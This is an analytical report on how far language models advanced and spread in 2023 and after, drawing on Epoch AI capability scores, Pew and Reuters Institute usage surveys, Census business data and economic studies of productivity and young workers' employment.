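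Epoch AI has no score for GPT-4 Turbo, the new version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. The April 2024 version scored 127.6. If the November version was just as good, it broke the record after eight months rather than almost twelve, but by less than two points. METR's time horizons for the March and November versions barely differ, which also suggests little improvement between them.

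Willison was surprised that nobody had beaten GPT-4 by the end of December. Google had made big claims for Gemini Ultra, the strongest version of its new model, but the public could not use it yet. But he counted more than ten organisations that had produced a model better than GPT-3, whereas a year earlier only OpenAI had released a generally useful language model.

The models that people could download improved the most. Meta's LLaMA-65B, which researchers received in February, scored about three points below GPT-3.5 Turbo on Epoch AI's scale. Llama 2-70B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July, and its licence allowed businesses to use it. Mixtral, released on 11 December, scored about five points above the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and level with the November version. HunterJay had predicted a downloadable model as good as GPT-3.5 by late 2023 and later marked that prediction as false, but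 by Epoch AI's scores it was correct.

Small models improved even faster. Three of the models that came out in 2023 had about 7 billion parameters. Meta's first one scored 95.4 in February, its successor scored 97.8 in July, and Mistral 7B scored 111.5 in September. That is a gain of 16 points in seven months, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Mistral 7B matched Falcon-180B, a model from Abu Dhabi released the same month with about 25 times as many parameters.

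Smaller models need less memory and can run on cheaper hardware. In January, Willison thought it would be years before he could run a useful language model on his own computer. By March, a programmer had got Meta's first Llama working on a MacBook, and at the end of the year Willison was running Mistral 7B on his iPhone. Training also became cheaper. He calculated that Microsoft had trained Phi-2, a small model released in December, for about $35,000, although it scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo on the index.

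This was technical progress, but most people had little reason to notice it. For someone who already used ChatGPT for free, a model on a phone offered privacy and independence but not better answers. The change mattered more to businesses and programmers, who could now build on a model without paying OpenAI or sending it their data.

The index covers only language models, so it can also leave out improvements that people noticed. In the autumn, when the record on the index did not change, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users ask questions about photographs and gave them a new image generator, DALL·E 3.

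### A moderate improvement or a new kind of tool?

The same results support two opinions of GPT-4. One is that it was a moderate improvement. Its essays were no better than the earlier model's, and reviewers did not prefer its answers to some requests. On Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, both models ranked below the 5th percentile of human contestants. OpenAI acknowledged that the new model had "similar limitations" to earlier ones. The smooth loss curve also fits this view, since GPT-4 came from the same method on a larger scale.

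The opposite view is that a moderate gain in points can take a model from failing an exam badly to passing it, and so make it useful for different things. GPT-3.5 got more than four in ten of the school mathematics problems wrong, so a parent could hardly use it to check homework. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten wrong, even if its training makes that figure too favourable. Martínez, who had good reason to play down the bar exam result, still called it "clearly an impressive leap" over GPT-3.5.

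People may also disagree because they compare GPT-4 with different models. Epoch AI describes the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as dramatic, but on MMLU, more than half of that rise had already happened by GPT-3.5. A programmer who had last tried GPT-3 in 2020 would have seen a much larger change in March 2023 than someone who had been using ChatGPT since December.

The threshold argument is stronger for mathematics, exams and short programs than for everyday writing. The argument also depends on whether people began to use GPT-4 for new things, which test scores cannot show. In programming, GPT-4 still failed almost three-quarters of the medium LeetCode puzzles, so it could help a programmer but not take over the work.

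On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores about 13 points higher than the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and about eight points higher than the November version. Epoch AI has no score for the 2022 version of GPT-3.5, so neither figure measures exactly what a user gained in March 2023.

| Later step | Dates | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2023 to June 2024 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 | June 2024 to December 2024 | 13 |
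| o1 to GPT-5 | December 2024 to August 2025 | 7 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | August 2025 to April 2026 | 11 |

By this measure, the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 was large but not unique. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, was about as big and took only six months. After April 2024 the index rose by roughly 15 points a year, fast enough to match the 13-point gain of GPT-4 in less than a year. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.3 put the best models of spring 2026 more than 35 points ahead of GPT-4, almost three times GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo.

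The top-ranked model has also changed much more often since 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks. Frequent changes do not prove fast progress, because a new leader may be ahead by only a fraction of a point. But they gave people who wanted the best available model far more reason to switch in later years than in the last nine months of 2023.

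## What did ordinary people notice and use?

On 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center began asking a large sample of Americans whether they had heard of ChatGPT. It has asked about ChatGPT every year since. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of being selected, including people with no interest in technology. Its surveys are therefore a good record of how far ChatGPT spread beyond the people who write about AI.

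### Hearing about ChatGPT and trying it

In that March survey, within four months of ChatGPT's launch, 58% of American adults had heard at least a little about it and 14% had tried it, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023). Only 18% had heard "a lot", so most of those who had heard of it had heard only a little.

Pew's later figures come from *Most Americans haven’t used ChatGPT* for July 2023, *Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up* for February 2024, *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* for early 2025, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) for February 2026.

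| Survey dates | Adults asked | Had heard of ChatGPT | Had used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 19 March 2023 | 10,701 | 58% | 14% |
| 17 to 23 July 2023 | 5,057 | About 75% | 18% |
| 7 to 11 February 2024 | 10,133 | 66% | 23% |
| 24 February to 2 March 2025 | 5,123 | 79% | 34% |
| 17 to 23 February 2026 | 5,119 | 87% (any chatbot) | 44% |

Pew changed its questions between surveys, so the figures in the last column are not fully comparable. In March 2023 it counted people who had used ChatGPT for entertainment, learning or work, and from July it asked whether they had ever used it. The new wording may explain part of the small rise between those surveys. In 2026 Pew asked about several chatbots together and reported how many people "ever use" each one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have said yes to the earlier question but might say no to the 2026 one.

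The awareness figure for July 2023 is calculated from two Pew percentages. People who had used ChatGPT made up 24% of those who had heard of it and 18% of all adults, so about three-quarters of adults had heard of it. Because Pew rounds its percentages, the true figure could be anywhere from 71% to 79%. The lower figure for February 2024 comes from a question about election information, in which 34% said they had not heard of ChatGPT. The samples or questions probably differed, since millions of people are unlikely to have forgotten about ChatGPT in seven months. Awareness at the end of 2023 was probably between two-thirds and three-quarters.

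Awareness of AI in general was already much higher. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 85% of adults had heard at least a little about AI in 2022 and 90% had in 2023. The share who had heard a lot rose from 26% to 33% over the same period, then by another seven points in each of the next two years. ChatGPT's first year was therefore not unusual by this measure. In 2023, most Americans also learned the name of a particular AI program they could try.

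Age made more difference to use than anything else that Pew reported. This is the share of each age group that had used ChatGPT, from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026):

| Age | July 2023 | February 2024 | Early 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| 30 to 49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| 50 to 64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

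No age group passed the use test in 2023. Adults under 30 passed it between February 2024 and early 2025, and those aged 30 to 49 passed it about a year later. In the latest year, use rose by only three points among adults under 30, who now have less room to grow, and by 14 points among those aged 30 to 49.

More educated people were also more likely to have heard of ChatGPT and to have tried it. In March 2023, about eight in ten people with a postgraduate degree had heard of it, compared with only 41% of those who had not gone beyond high school, despite constant newspaper coverage. In February 2024, 37% of people with a postgraduate degree had used it, as had 29% of those with only a bachelor's degree, 23% of those with some college education and 12% of those with a high-school diploma or less. A year later the figures were 52%, 51%, 33% and 18%. Use had grown in every group, but the most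 educated were still almost three times as likely to have tried ChatGPT as the least educated.

These gaps help explain why people who wrote about AI could misjudge its reach. By the end of 2023, a journalist with a degree whose friends were mostly under 40 could easily have known more users than non-users, even though more than three-quarters of American adults had never used ChatGPT.

### From a first try to a habit

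The share of people who have ever used ChatGPT can hardly fall, because it includes those who tried it once and stopped. Whether people came back is more useful for the changed routine test.

In Pew's first survey, 35% of the Americans who had tried ChatGPT by March 2023 had found it extremely or very useful, 39% somewhat useful, and 27% not very useful or not useful at all. Two in five users under 50 had found it extremely or very useful, compared with about a quarter of older users. These ratings don't show whether the people who found it somewhat useful used it again.

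Reuters Institute's *What does the public in six countries think of generative AI* has direct figures on frequency. The institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford, had the polling company YouGov question about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between 28 March and 30 April 2024. About half of all respondents had heard of ChatGPT, from 41% in Argentina to 61% in Denmark. The share who used it daily was far smaller:

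| Country | Used ChatGPT daily, spring 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | 7% |
| United Kingdom | 2% |
| France | 2% |
| Japan | 1% |

Many people who had used generative AI had used it only once or twice. On average across the six countries, 56% of people aged 18 to 24 had tried ChatGPT, compared with 16% of those aged 55 and over. Even among the young users, slightly more than half used it monthly or less.

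On average, 11% of YouGov's respondents had used generative AI to answer factual questions, 10% to ask for advice, 9% to write emails and 8% to write essays. Eleven percent had made text, pictures or other media just to play around, and 9% had looked up information for the same reason. Only 5% had used it to get the latest news, partly because the free version of ChatGPT could not yet search the web. In every country except Argentina, people were slightly more likely to use generative AI in private life than at work or school.

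These YouGov figures are probably too high because, unlike Pew, YouGov draws its samples from an online panel that people sign up for themselves. The Reuters Institute acknowledges that such panels contain too many well-educated and socially active people. They also miss everyone who is not online. Daily ChatGPT use among all British adults was therefore probably no higher than the 2% found in this sample. Even in this sample, 30% had not heard of any of the popular AI tools, including ChatGPT, in the spring of 2024.

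The survey took place several months after the end of 2023, so daily use was probably a little lower in December. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that AI had become routine for the typical adult in any of these countries during ChatGPT's first year. The institute repeated the survey a year later, and Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that use had increased substantially.

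### Where the figure of 100 million users came from

The best-known statistic about ChatGPT's early growth, that it gained 100 million users in two months, is an estimate by analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, not a figure published by OpenAI. Hu (2023) reported on their research note in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, published by Reuters on 2 February. The analysts used data from Similarweb, which estimates how many people visit websites, and estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly active users in January. They wrote that they could not recall a faster rise in 20 years of following internet companies. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users after its worldwide launch, and Instagram two and a half years.

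In the same note, UBS estimated that ChatGPT had passed 100 million and reached 123 million unique visitors a month by late January, up 116% from the month before (Wodecki, 2023, *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*). ITIF's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT user base has grown faster than TikTok’s or Instagram’s* (2023) quotes a consistent UBS figure of 57 million users at the end of December, since a 116% increase on that is about 123 million.

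Visitors to a website are not quite the same as users. A person who opens ChatGPT on a laptop and later on a phone can count as two visitors, and a person who reads the front page and leaves can count as one. Wodecki also reports 266 million "total users" since launch, again from Similarweb, but this figure probably refers to visits. It cannot be a count of different people on the same basis, because 57 million in December and 123 million in January add up to only 180 million, even if nobody came in both months.

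Pew's survey suggests that the UBS estimate was at least about the right size. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so 14% of them is about 36 million people who had tried ChatGPT by the middle of March. That is consistent with a worldwide total of 100 million or more. By then the estimate was already being repeated as fact, including by Pew, which wrote that ChatGPT had passed 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

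The UBS note also shows that most people used ChatGPT lightly. It had about 13 million unique visitors on an average day in January, which works out to between three and four days that month for each of the 123 million visitors. Enthusiasts who came every day would have pulled this average up, so the typical visitor probably came less often.

OpenAI gave its own count on 6 November 2023, when Sam Altman told the company's first developer conference that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly active users (Brady, 2023, *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*). The January figure was also 100 million, but it counted monthly users, so the matching numbers do not mean that ChatGPT had stopped growing. Somebody who uses ChatGPT on one day a month always counts as a monthly user but has only about a one in four chance of counting in any given week. A hundred million people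 with that habit would produce roughly 25 million weekly users. To reach 100 million a week, ChatGPT needed many more users than in January, users who came back much more often, or some of both.

The weekly count also has a better basis, because people had to sign in to use ChatGPT in 2023 and OpenAI could count the accounts in use. But nobody outside the company could check the count, and some people had more than one account.

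### The fall in traffic that summer

Between those two milestones, ChatGPT's website lost visitors for the first time. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Drops About 10% in Traffic as the Novelty Wears Off* estimated that visits fell by 9.7% worldwide from May to June 2023 and by 10.3% in the United States. Verdict put the totals at 1.8 billion visits in May and 1.6 billion in June, and reported that early data for July pointed to a further fall. Unique visitors fell by only 5.7%, so the average visitor must also have come about 4% less often.

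Analysts disagreed about why ChatGPT's traffic fell. Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT’s explosive growth shows first decline in traffic since launch* (2023) reported that David Carr of Similarweb thought the novelty was wearing off, while Rishi Jaluria of RBC Capital Markets saw a demand for generative AI with up-to-date information, which the free ChatGPT lacked. Pastis (2023), in *ChatGPT suddenly ‘isn’t booming anymore,’ Google A.I. researcher says*, reported another explanation, that pupils had no homework in the summer holidays.

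Homework alone seems too small a cause to explain the fall. Pew found that 13% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, K-12 Dive reported. With around 22 million Americans aged 13 to 17, that would be about three million people, while more than 45 million adults had tried ChatGPT by July. University students, who were also on holiday, were probably a larger group, since adults under 30 were the keenest users. The holidays may well explain part of the fall if students used ChatGPT more often than other people.

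Amwal Al Ghad's *ChatGPT’s traffic drops by 9.7% in June* notes that some users may also have moved from the website to the iPhone app, which OpenAI had released in May. Such a shift can make website traffic a misleading measure of use. The website of the rival chatbot Character.AI lost 32% of its visits in June, but Similarweb later found that growth in its app had more than made up for the loss. The evidence for ChatGPT is mixed. Engadget's *ChatGPT saw its first-ever user decline in June* reported that downloads of its iPhone app peaked early in June and then declined. That does not show that fewer people were using the app, because download figures don't count continued use by people who already have it.

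Carr's explanation is the most relevant to ordinary life, and the surveys partly support it, since many people tried ChatGPT once or twice and then stopped using it. But the drop in traffic was modest for a product whose traffic had multiplied within months, and the weekly user figure Altman gave in November makes it unlikely that the public as a whole had lost interest. Pew also found that more people had tried ChatGPT by February 2024 than by July 2023, although that figure includes everyone who had ever tried it, so it could have risen even if most of the earlier users had left.

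### Was it faster than the personal computer and the internet?

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) measured how many Americans used generative AI at home and at work, and compared this with how many used the personal computer and the internet in their early years.

Bick and colleagues used data from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey that follows the methods of the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households and jobs. They questioned more than 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, according to *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The first version of their paper reported that 39% of this age group used generative AI. More than 24% of workers had used it at work in the previous week, and nearly one in nine used it every workday.

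The 39% is much higher than Pew's figures mostly because the economists left out people over 64, who rarely use chatbots, and asked about every kind of generative AI, not just ChatGPT. If we weight Pew's age groups by their approximate share of the population, about 28% of Americans under 65 had used ChatGPT in February 2024 and about 40% a year later, so 39% is quite plausible for all generative AI between those dates.

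To compare technologies, the economists counted the years from the first mass-market product of each kind. Harvard Gazette (2024) gives the results:

| Technology | Time since mass-market launch | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Under two years | Nearly 40% |
| Internet | Two years | 20% |
| Personal computer | Three years | 20% |

The figure for the personal computer is the earliest the researchers could find, so they could not compare its first two years directly. In a later version of the paper, they specify that people took up generative AI faster overall than either of the older technologies, but only as fast as the personal computer at work.

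*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts overall use in late 2024 at nearly 40% in the NBER version and 45% in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis version. The working paper had not gone through peer review when Bick and colleagues revised it in February 2025. Neither point changes the main comparison, since even the lower figure is almost double the one for the internet.

A more serious objection is that ChatGPT cost much less to start using than the PC or the internet did. The most basic version of the first IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981. A household that wanted the internet in the 1990s usually needed a computer, a modem and a monthly subscription. ChatGPT was a free web page, and most Americans already owned a device that could open it. Much of its quick spread was therefore due to the PC and the internet, the two technologies it supposedly outpaced. A fairer comparison might be with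 other free online services such as Instagram or TikTok, which also needed no new equipment. UBS's estimate suggests that ChatGPT grew faster than these too, though the bank took its figures for them from a different data company, Sensor Tower.

Economists are interested in how fast people adopt a technology because the speed is supposed to predict how much the economy will change. Free access can make that prediction less reliable, because a family that had spent more than a thousand dollars on a computer had a strong reason to find a use for it, while someone who tried a free chatbot did not. The reason for fast adoption doesn't matter if the question is simply how many people a technology has reached. If 39% of working-age adults use generative AI, it can affect their lives just as much whether they paid $1,565 for it or nothing.

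The figures for work fit this objection. Generative AI had no lead over the personal computer at work, where employers usually bought the computers and the price mattered less to the individual worker. But price is only one possible explanation, because other obstacles, such as company rules against pasting confidential documents into a chatbot, could have slowed the spread of generative AI at work.

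The choice of starting date also affects the result. Generative AI took 21 months to reach 39% if we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but more than four years if we count from GPT-3's in 2020. ChatGPT is the more sensible starting point because GPT-3 was mainly a tool for developers. Hobbyists had bought personal computers for years before IBM sold one, though, so an earlier starting date would make the personal computer's adoption look even slower.

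By February 2024, 14 months after ChatGPT's launch, 23% of adults had tried it at least once, according to Pew. The internet had reached 20% after two years. ChatGPT therefore spread unusually fast in its first year, but most adults had still not tried it.

### What reached people who never opened a chatbot

Americans with no interest in trying ChatGPT could still run into generative AI in 2023. In March many people saw a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, and some thought it was real until they learned that someone had made it with the image generator Midjourney. In May a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes.

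Parents might have heard about chatbots from a school or from their own children. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in January 2023, then dropped the ban in May. Pew found that 67% of American teenagers had heard of ChatGPT that year. Only 13% had used it for schoolwork, but teachers had to consider that a chatbot might have written any pupil's essay.

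People who didn't use chatbots were most likely to come across one in a search engine. Engadget reported that Microsoft's Bing gained visitors in February and March, when its chatbot became available in preview, but that its traffic had fallen almost to its earlier level by June. Google spent the following months testing AI-written answers above its search results in the United States. Most people who searched for a plumber in 2023 still got a page of links. Snapchat users were more likely to notice a change, because a chatbot called My AI appeared among their contacts that spring.

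Since then, search has become the main way people who avoid chatbots encounter generative AI. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% used chatbots. At least 11% of adults therefore read the summaries without using a chatbot, which hardly any American could have done in 2022.

### One hundred American adults

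We can use the surveys to estimate how many people in a hypothetical group of 100 adults, matched to the American population in age, would have passed each test by 31 December 2023.

In Pew's July 2023 survey, 75% of U.S. adults had heard of ChatGPT, compared with 66% in its February 2024 survey.

Out of 100 representative American adults at the end of 2023, about 22 had tried ChatGPT. This estimate is interpolated from Pew surveys that found 18% in July 2023 and 23% in February 2024. Of the 22, about eight were under 30, nine were in their thirties or forties, and four were between 50 and 64. Only one was 65 or older, although about 23 of the 100 were in that age group.

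The number of people whose routine had changed is harder to estimate, because no survey at the time asked about it directly. Daily use gives a reasonable minimum, since someone who uses ChatGPT every day is almost certainly doing some task differently. The Reuters Institute found that 7% of Americans used it daily in the spring of 2024. That figure came from an online panel a few months later than the period in question, so five people is a sensible guess for December. For a maximum, the institute found that more than half of young users opened ChatGPT monthly or less. If the same was true of users in general, fewer than 11 of the 22 used it more often, which puts the estimate between five and 11.

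The economists' survey gives a rough check on this estimate. In August 2024, nearly one in nine American workers used generative AI every workday. About 60 of our 100 adults have jobs, so six or seven of them would have been daily users at work by then. Our minimum of five for the end of 2023, eight months earlier, may be a little too high.

These numbers leave out people who changed a routine because of AI without using it, such as a teacher who stopped setting essays as homework. The median adult would pass the changed routine test only if at least about 40 of the 100 adults were in this group. Nothing in the surveys suggests a number close to that.

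The same exercise for February 2026 uses Pew's newest survey:

| Test | Adults out of 100, end of 2023 | Adults out of 100, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 66 to 75 | 87 |
| Use | About 22 | 49 |
| Changed routine | 5 to 11 | At least 24 |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the earlier figures cover only ChatGPT and the later ones cover all chatbots. This made little difference in 2023 because ChatGPT was by far the most widely used chatbot. The last figure again includes only daily users. According to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), another 25% of adults use chatbots several times a week or less, and some of them have surely changed how they do something too.

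More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, the median American adult was on the borderline of passing the use test. In a sample of about 5,000 adults, 49% used chatbots, so the true figure could be slightly above or below half. Of the non-users, 5% thought it highly likely that they would start within a year. If only those people did, use would reach about 52%. About 70% of non-users thought it unlikely that they would start within a year, and their most common major reason was a lack of interest. However, if reading an AI search summary counts as using AI, the median adult had already passed the test.

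ChatGPT use has grown much faster worldwide than among American adults. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, about one person in seven and twelve times the figure Altman gave in November 2023. The share of American adults who use ChatGPT only doubled over roughly the same period. Pew's 44% amounts to fewer than 120 million people, so even if all of them used ChatGPT every week, American adults would make up less than a tenth of its weekly users.

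## Did jobs, pay or output change?

A person who drafts emails with a chatbot has a new habit but usually the same job and pay, so this use does not meet the fourth test, which is whether a person's circumstances changed. Employers and clients make most decisions about jobs and pay, and few American businesses reported using AI in 2023.

### What businesses reported

In September 2023 the US Census Bureau began asking about AI in a survey of about 1.2 million businesses. It asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that 3.7% said yes that September and 5.4% did in late February 2024. Over the same period, the share of workers whose employer used AI rose from about 4.5% to nearly 9%. This share was higher because the largest firms used AI most.

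According to the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023), 13.8% of businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI, compared with about 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Among firms that did not expect to use AI in the next six months, 81% thought it did not apply to their business. This is not surprising, because many American firms are small builders, restaurants, hairdressers and dry cleaners. Surveys that miss such firms give very different results. In April 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey found that 55% of its respondents worked for organisations that used AI, but it surveyed only about 1,700 people worldwide, and far too many of them were in technology and media.

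The low Census figures include much more than chatbots. Only 11% of the firms that used AI listed large language models, while 28% listed marketing automation, though some may have used a language model inside another product without knowing it. An earlier Census survey found that 3.2% of firms used AI between 2016 and 2018. The figure for February 2024 is 6.0% when firms that answered "do not know" are left out, as they were in the earlier survey. Business use had nearly doubled since before the pandemic, but it did not rise sharply in the year after ChatGPT's release.

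The question also missed some uses. A plumbing company whose office manager wrote reminders to customers with ChatGPT could truthfully answer that it did not use AI to produce its services. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began to ask about AI in any business function, which includes marketing, administration and finance. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the measured share jumped from about 10% to 17%, with no sudden surge in actual use. Figures from before and after that change should not be read as a single trend:

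| Period | What the question covered | Share of firms | Share weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% | About 4.5% |
| Late February 2024 | Producing goods or services | 5.4% | Nearly 9% |
| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% | Not given |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Any business function | 18% | 32% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Any business function | 17% to 20% | Not given |

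The last two rows come from two Census Bureau publications, the working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) and *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). If the broader wording had raised the reported share by the same proportion in September 2023, about 6% of firms would have reported using AI.

Between December 2023 and February 2024, the Census Bureau also asked firms how AI had affected their workforce in the previous six months. About 27% of the firms that used AI had given it tasks that employees used to do, but most of these had handed over only a small number. Almost 95% of the firms using AI said it had not changed their headcount, while 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Since only about one firm in 20 used AI, roughly one American firm in 800 had cut its headcount because of it. Half of the firms using AI had made no other changes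 to use it, such as training staff or buying cloud services.

### Large gains on single tasks

These results seem hard to reconcile with experiments that found large benefits from AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks suited to their occupations and paid them more for better work. A random half could use ChatGPT, so any average difference between the groups should be due to ChatGPT. The people with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, enough to finish about two-thirds more tasks in an hour.

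The quality of work done with ChatGPT also rose by 18%, and the gap between stronger and weaker workers narrowed, according to the published abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023). Two weeks after the experiment, participants who had used ChatGPT were twice as likely as the others to report using it in their real jobs. However, the tasks were short and self-contained, whereas a real report often requires knowledge of a particular client or figures that a colleague has not sent yet.

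In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats with customers. The company introduced the assistant in phases, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more problems per hour. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that the study covered 5,179 agents and that newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the best and most experienced gained little. The assistant may have taught beginners what the best agents already did.

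This study appeared in 2023, but it records an earlier change. The company introduced most of the assistants in 2020 and 2021, and they used a version of GPT-3. The result shows that models older than ChatGPT could already raise output in a suitable job.

It may not apply to every support desk either. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI improved the agents' conversations with customers but not how well they resolved the problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents.

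A gain of 14% or 40% on one task becomes much smaller in national figures. Suppose that 5% of workers used a chatbot for writing, that writing took up a tenth of their week, and that they saved 40% of that time. The total saving would be:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.002, or 0.2% of all working hours

National output would rise by 0.2% only if these workers used all the time they saved to produce more. Some would take a longer break, and others would have to wait for someone else. If a press officer writes a statement in 18 minutes instead of 30, it won't be published any sooner if her manager doesn't read it until after lunch. Measures of output can also miss improvements in quality, such as a clearer internal memo, because the memo isn't sold.

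### Freelancers and Danish employees

Freelancers who sell separate pieces of writing are more exposed than employees, because a client who decides to use ChatGPT can stop placing orders without dismissing anyone. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on a large online platform before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared those in strongly affected fields, such as writing, with those in less affected fields.

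In the months after the release, the affected group got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have. The economists found that freelancers who made images had similar losses after the new image generators came out. A good record on the platform did not protect freelancers from these losses.

This is the best evidence that AI had changed some people's incomes by the end of 2023. The average loss was small, at 5%, but that could mean most freelancers lost almost nothing while a few lost most of their work. The study also doesn't show what happened to their total income, since some may have found clients elsewhere.

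Employees in Denmark fared differently. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed able to change, including journalism, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. According to Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026), the study found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The Danish users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, far less than the 40% in Noy and Zhang's experiment, because chatbots helped with only part of their work.

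If the Danish workers' pay and hours had hardly changed after two years, they had probably not changed much after one. But the study mainly covers people who already had jobs. If employers had responded to AI by hiring fewer beginners, the survey would not include the people they didn't hire.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, look for that effect in the United States. They use records from ADP, a payroll-processing company, that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and track employment in each group by age.

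Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore ended about 19% lower than in the rest. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young workers but not dismissing them more often, and base pay differed little.

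The study's headline figure has grown with each version, from 13% to 16% to 19%, but the first two figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. On the simpler measure behind the 19%, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, 2026) stress that these patterns are descriptive and do not establish that AI caused the gap.

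In the raw figures, young workers in jobs exposed to AI began to fall behind around the time of ChatGPT's release. But a firm that stops hiring altogether may be short of money. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, compared workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. On this comparison, the decline becomes notable only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier declines at least partly to other causes. The exact date is uncertain because estimates of this kind became less stable after the economists improved their data.

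The evidence for a large effect in 2023 is even weaker in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind that in the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only about two points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The survey's margin of error includes zero. ADP's clients tend to be larger than average, and its sample overrepresents people in exposed occupations.

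### Interest rates and remote work

Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet (2026) think the pattern reflects a classic economic shock rather than early damage from AI. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. The two economists date the turn in AI-exposed jobs to months before ChatGPT appeared, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

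Brynjolfsson and his co-authors replied that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be among the least exposed to AI. They also repeated their calculation while allowing for several other differences between occupations. The table shows how far employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by June 2026:

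| Difference between occupations taken into account | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for education makes by far the most difference. This may be because something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or the adjustment may be removing part of AI's own effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The data do not show which explanation is right.

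Of the rival explanations, remote work has the most evidence. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations that suit remote work are largely those that language models can help with. When analysed separately, exposure to remote work and exposure to AI each predicted a clear fall in the share of new hires who were junior. When the economists analysed them together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared.

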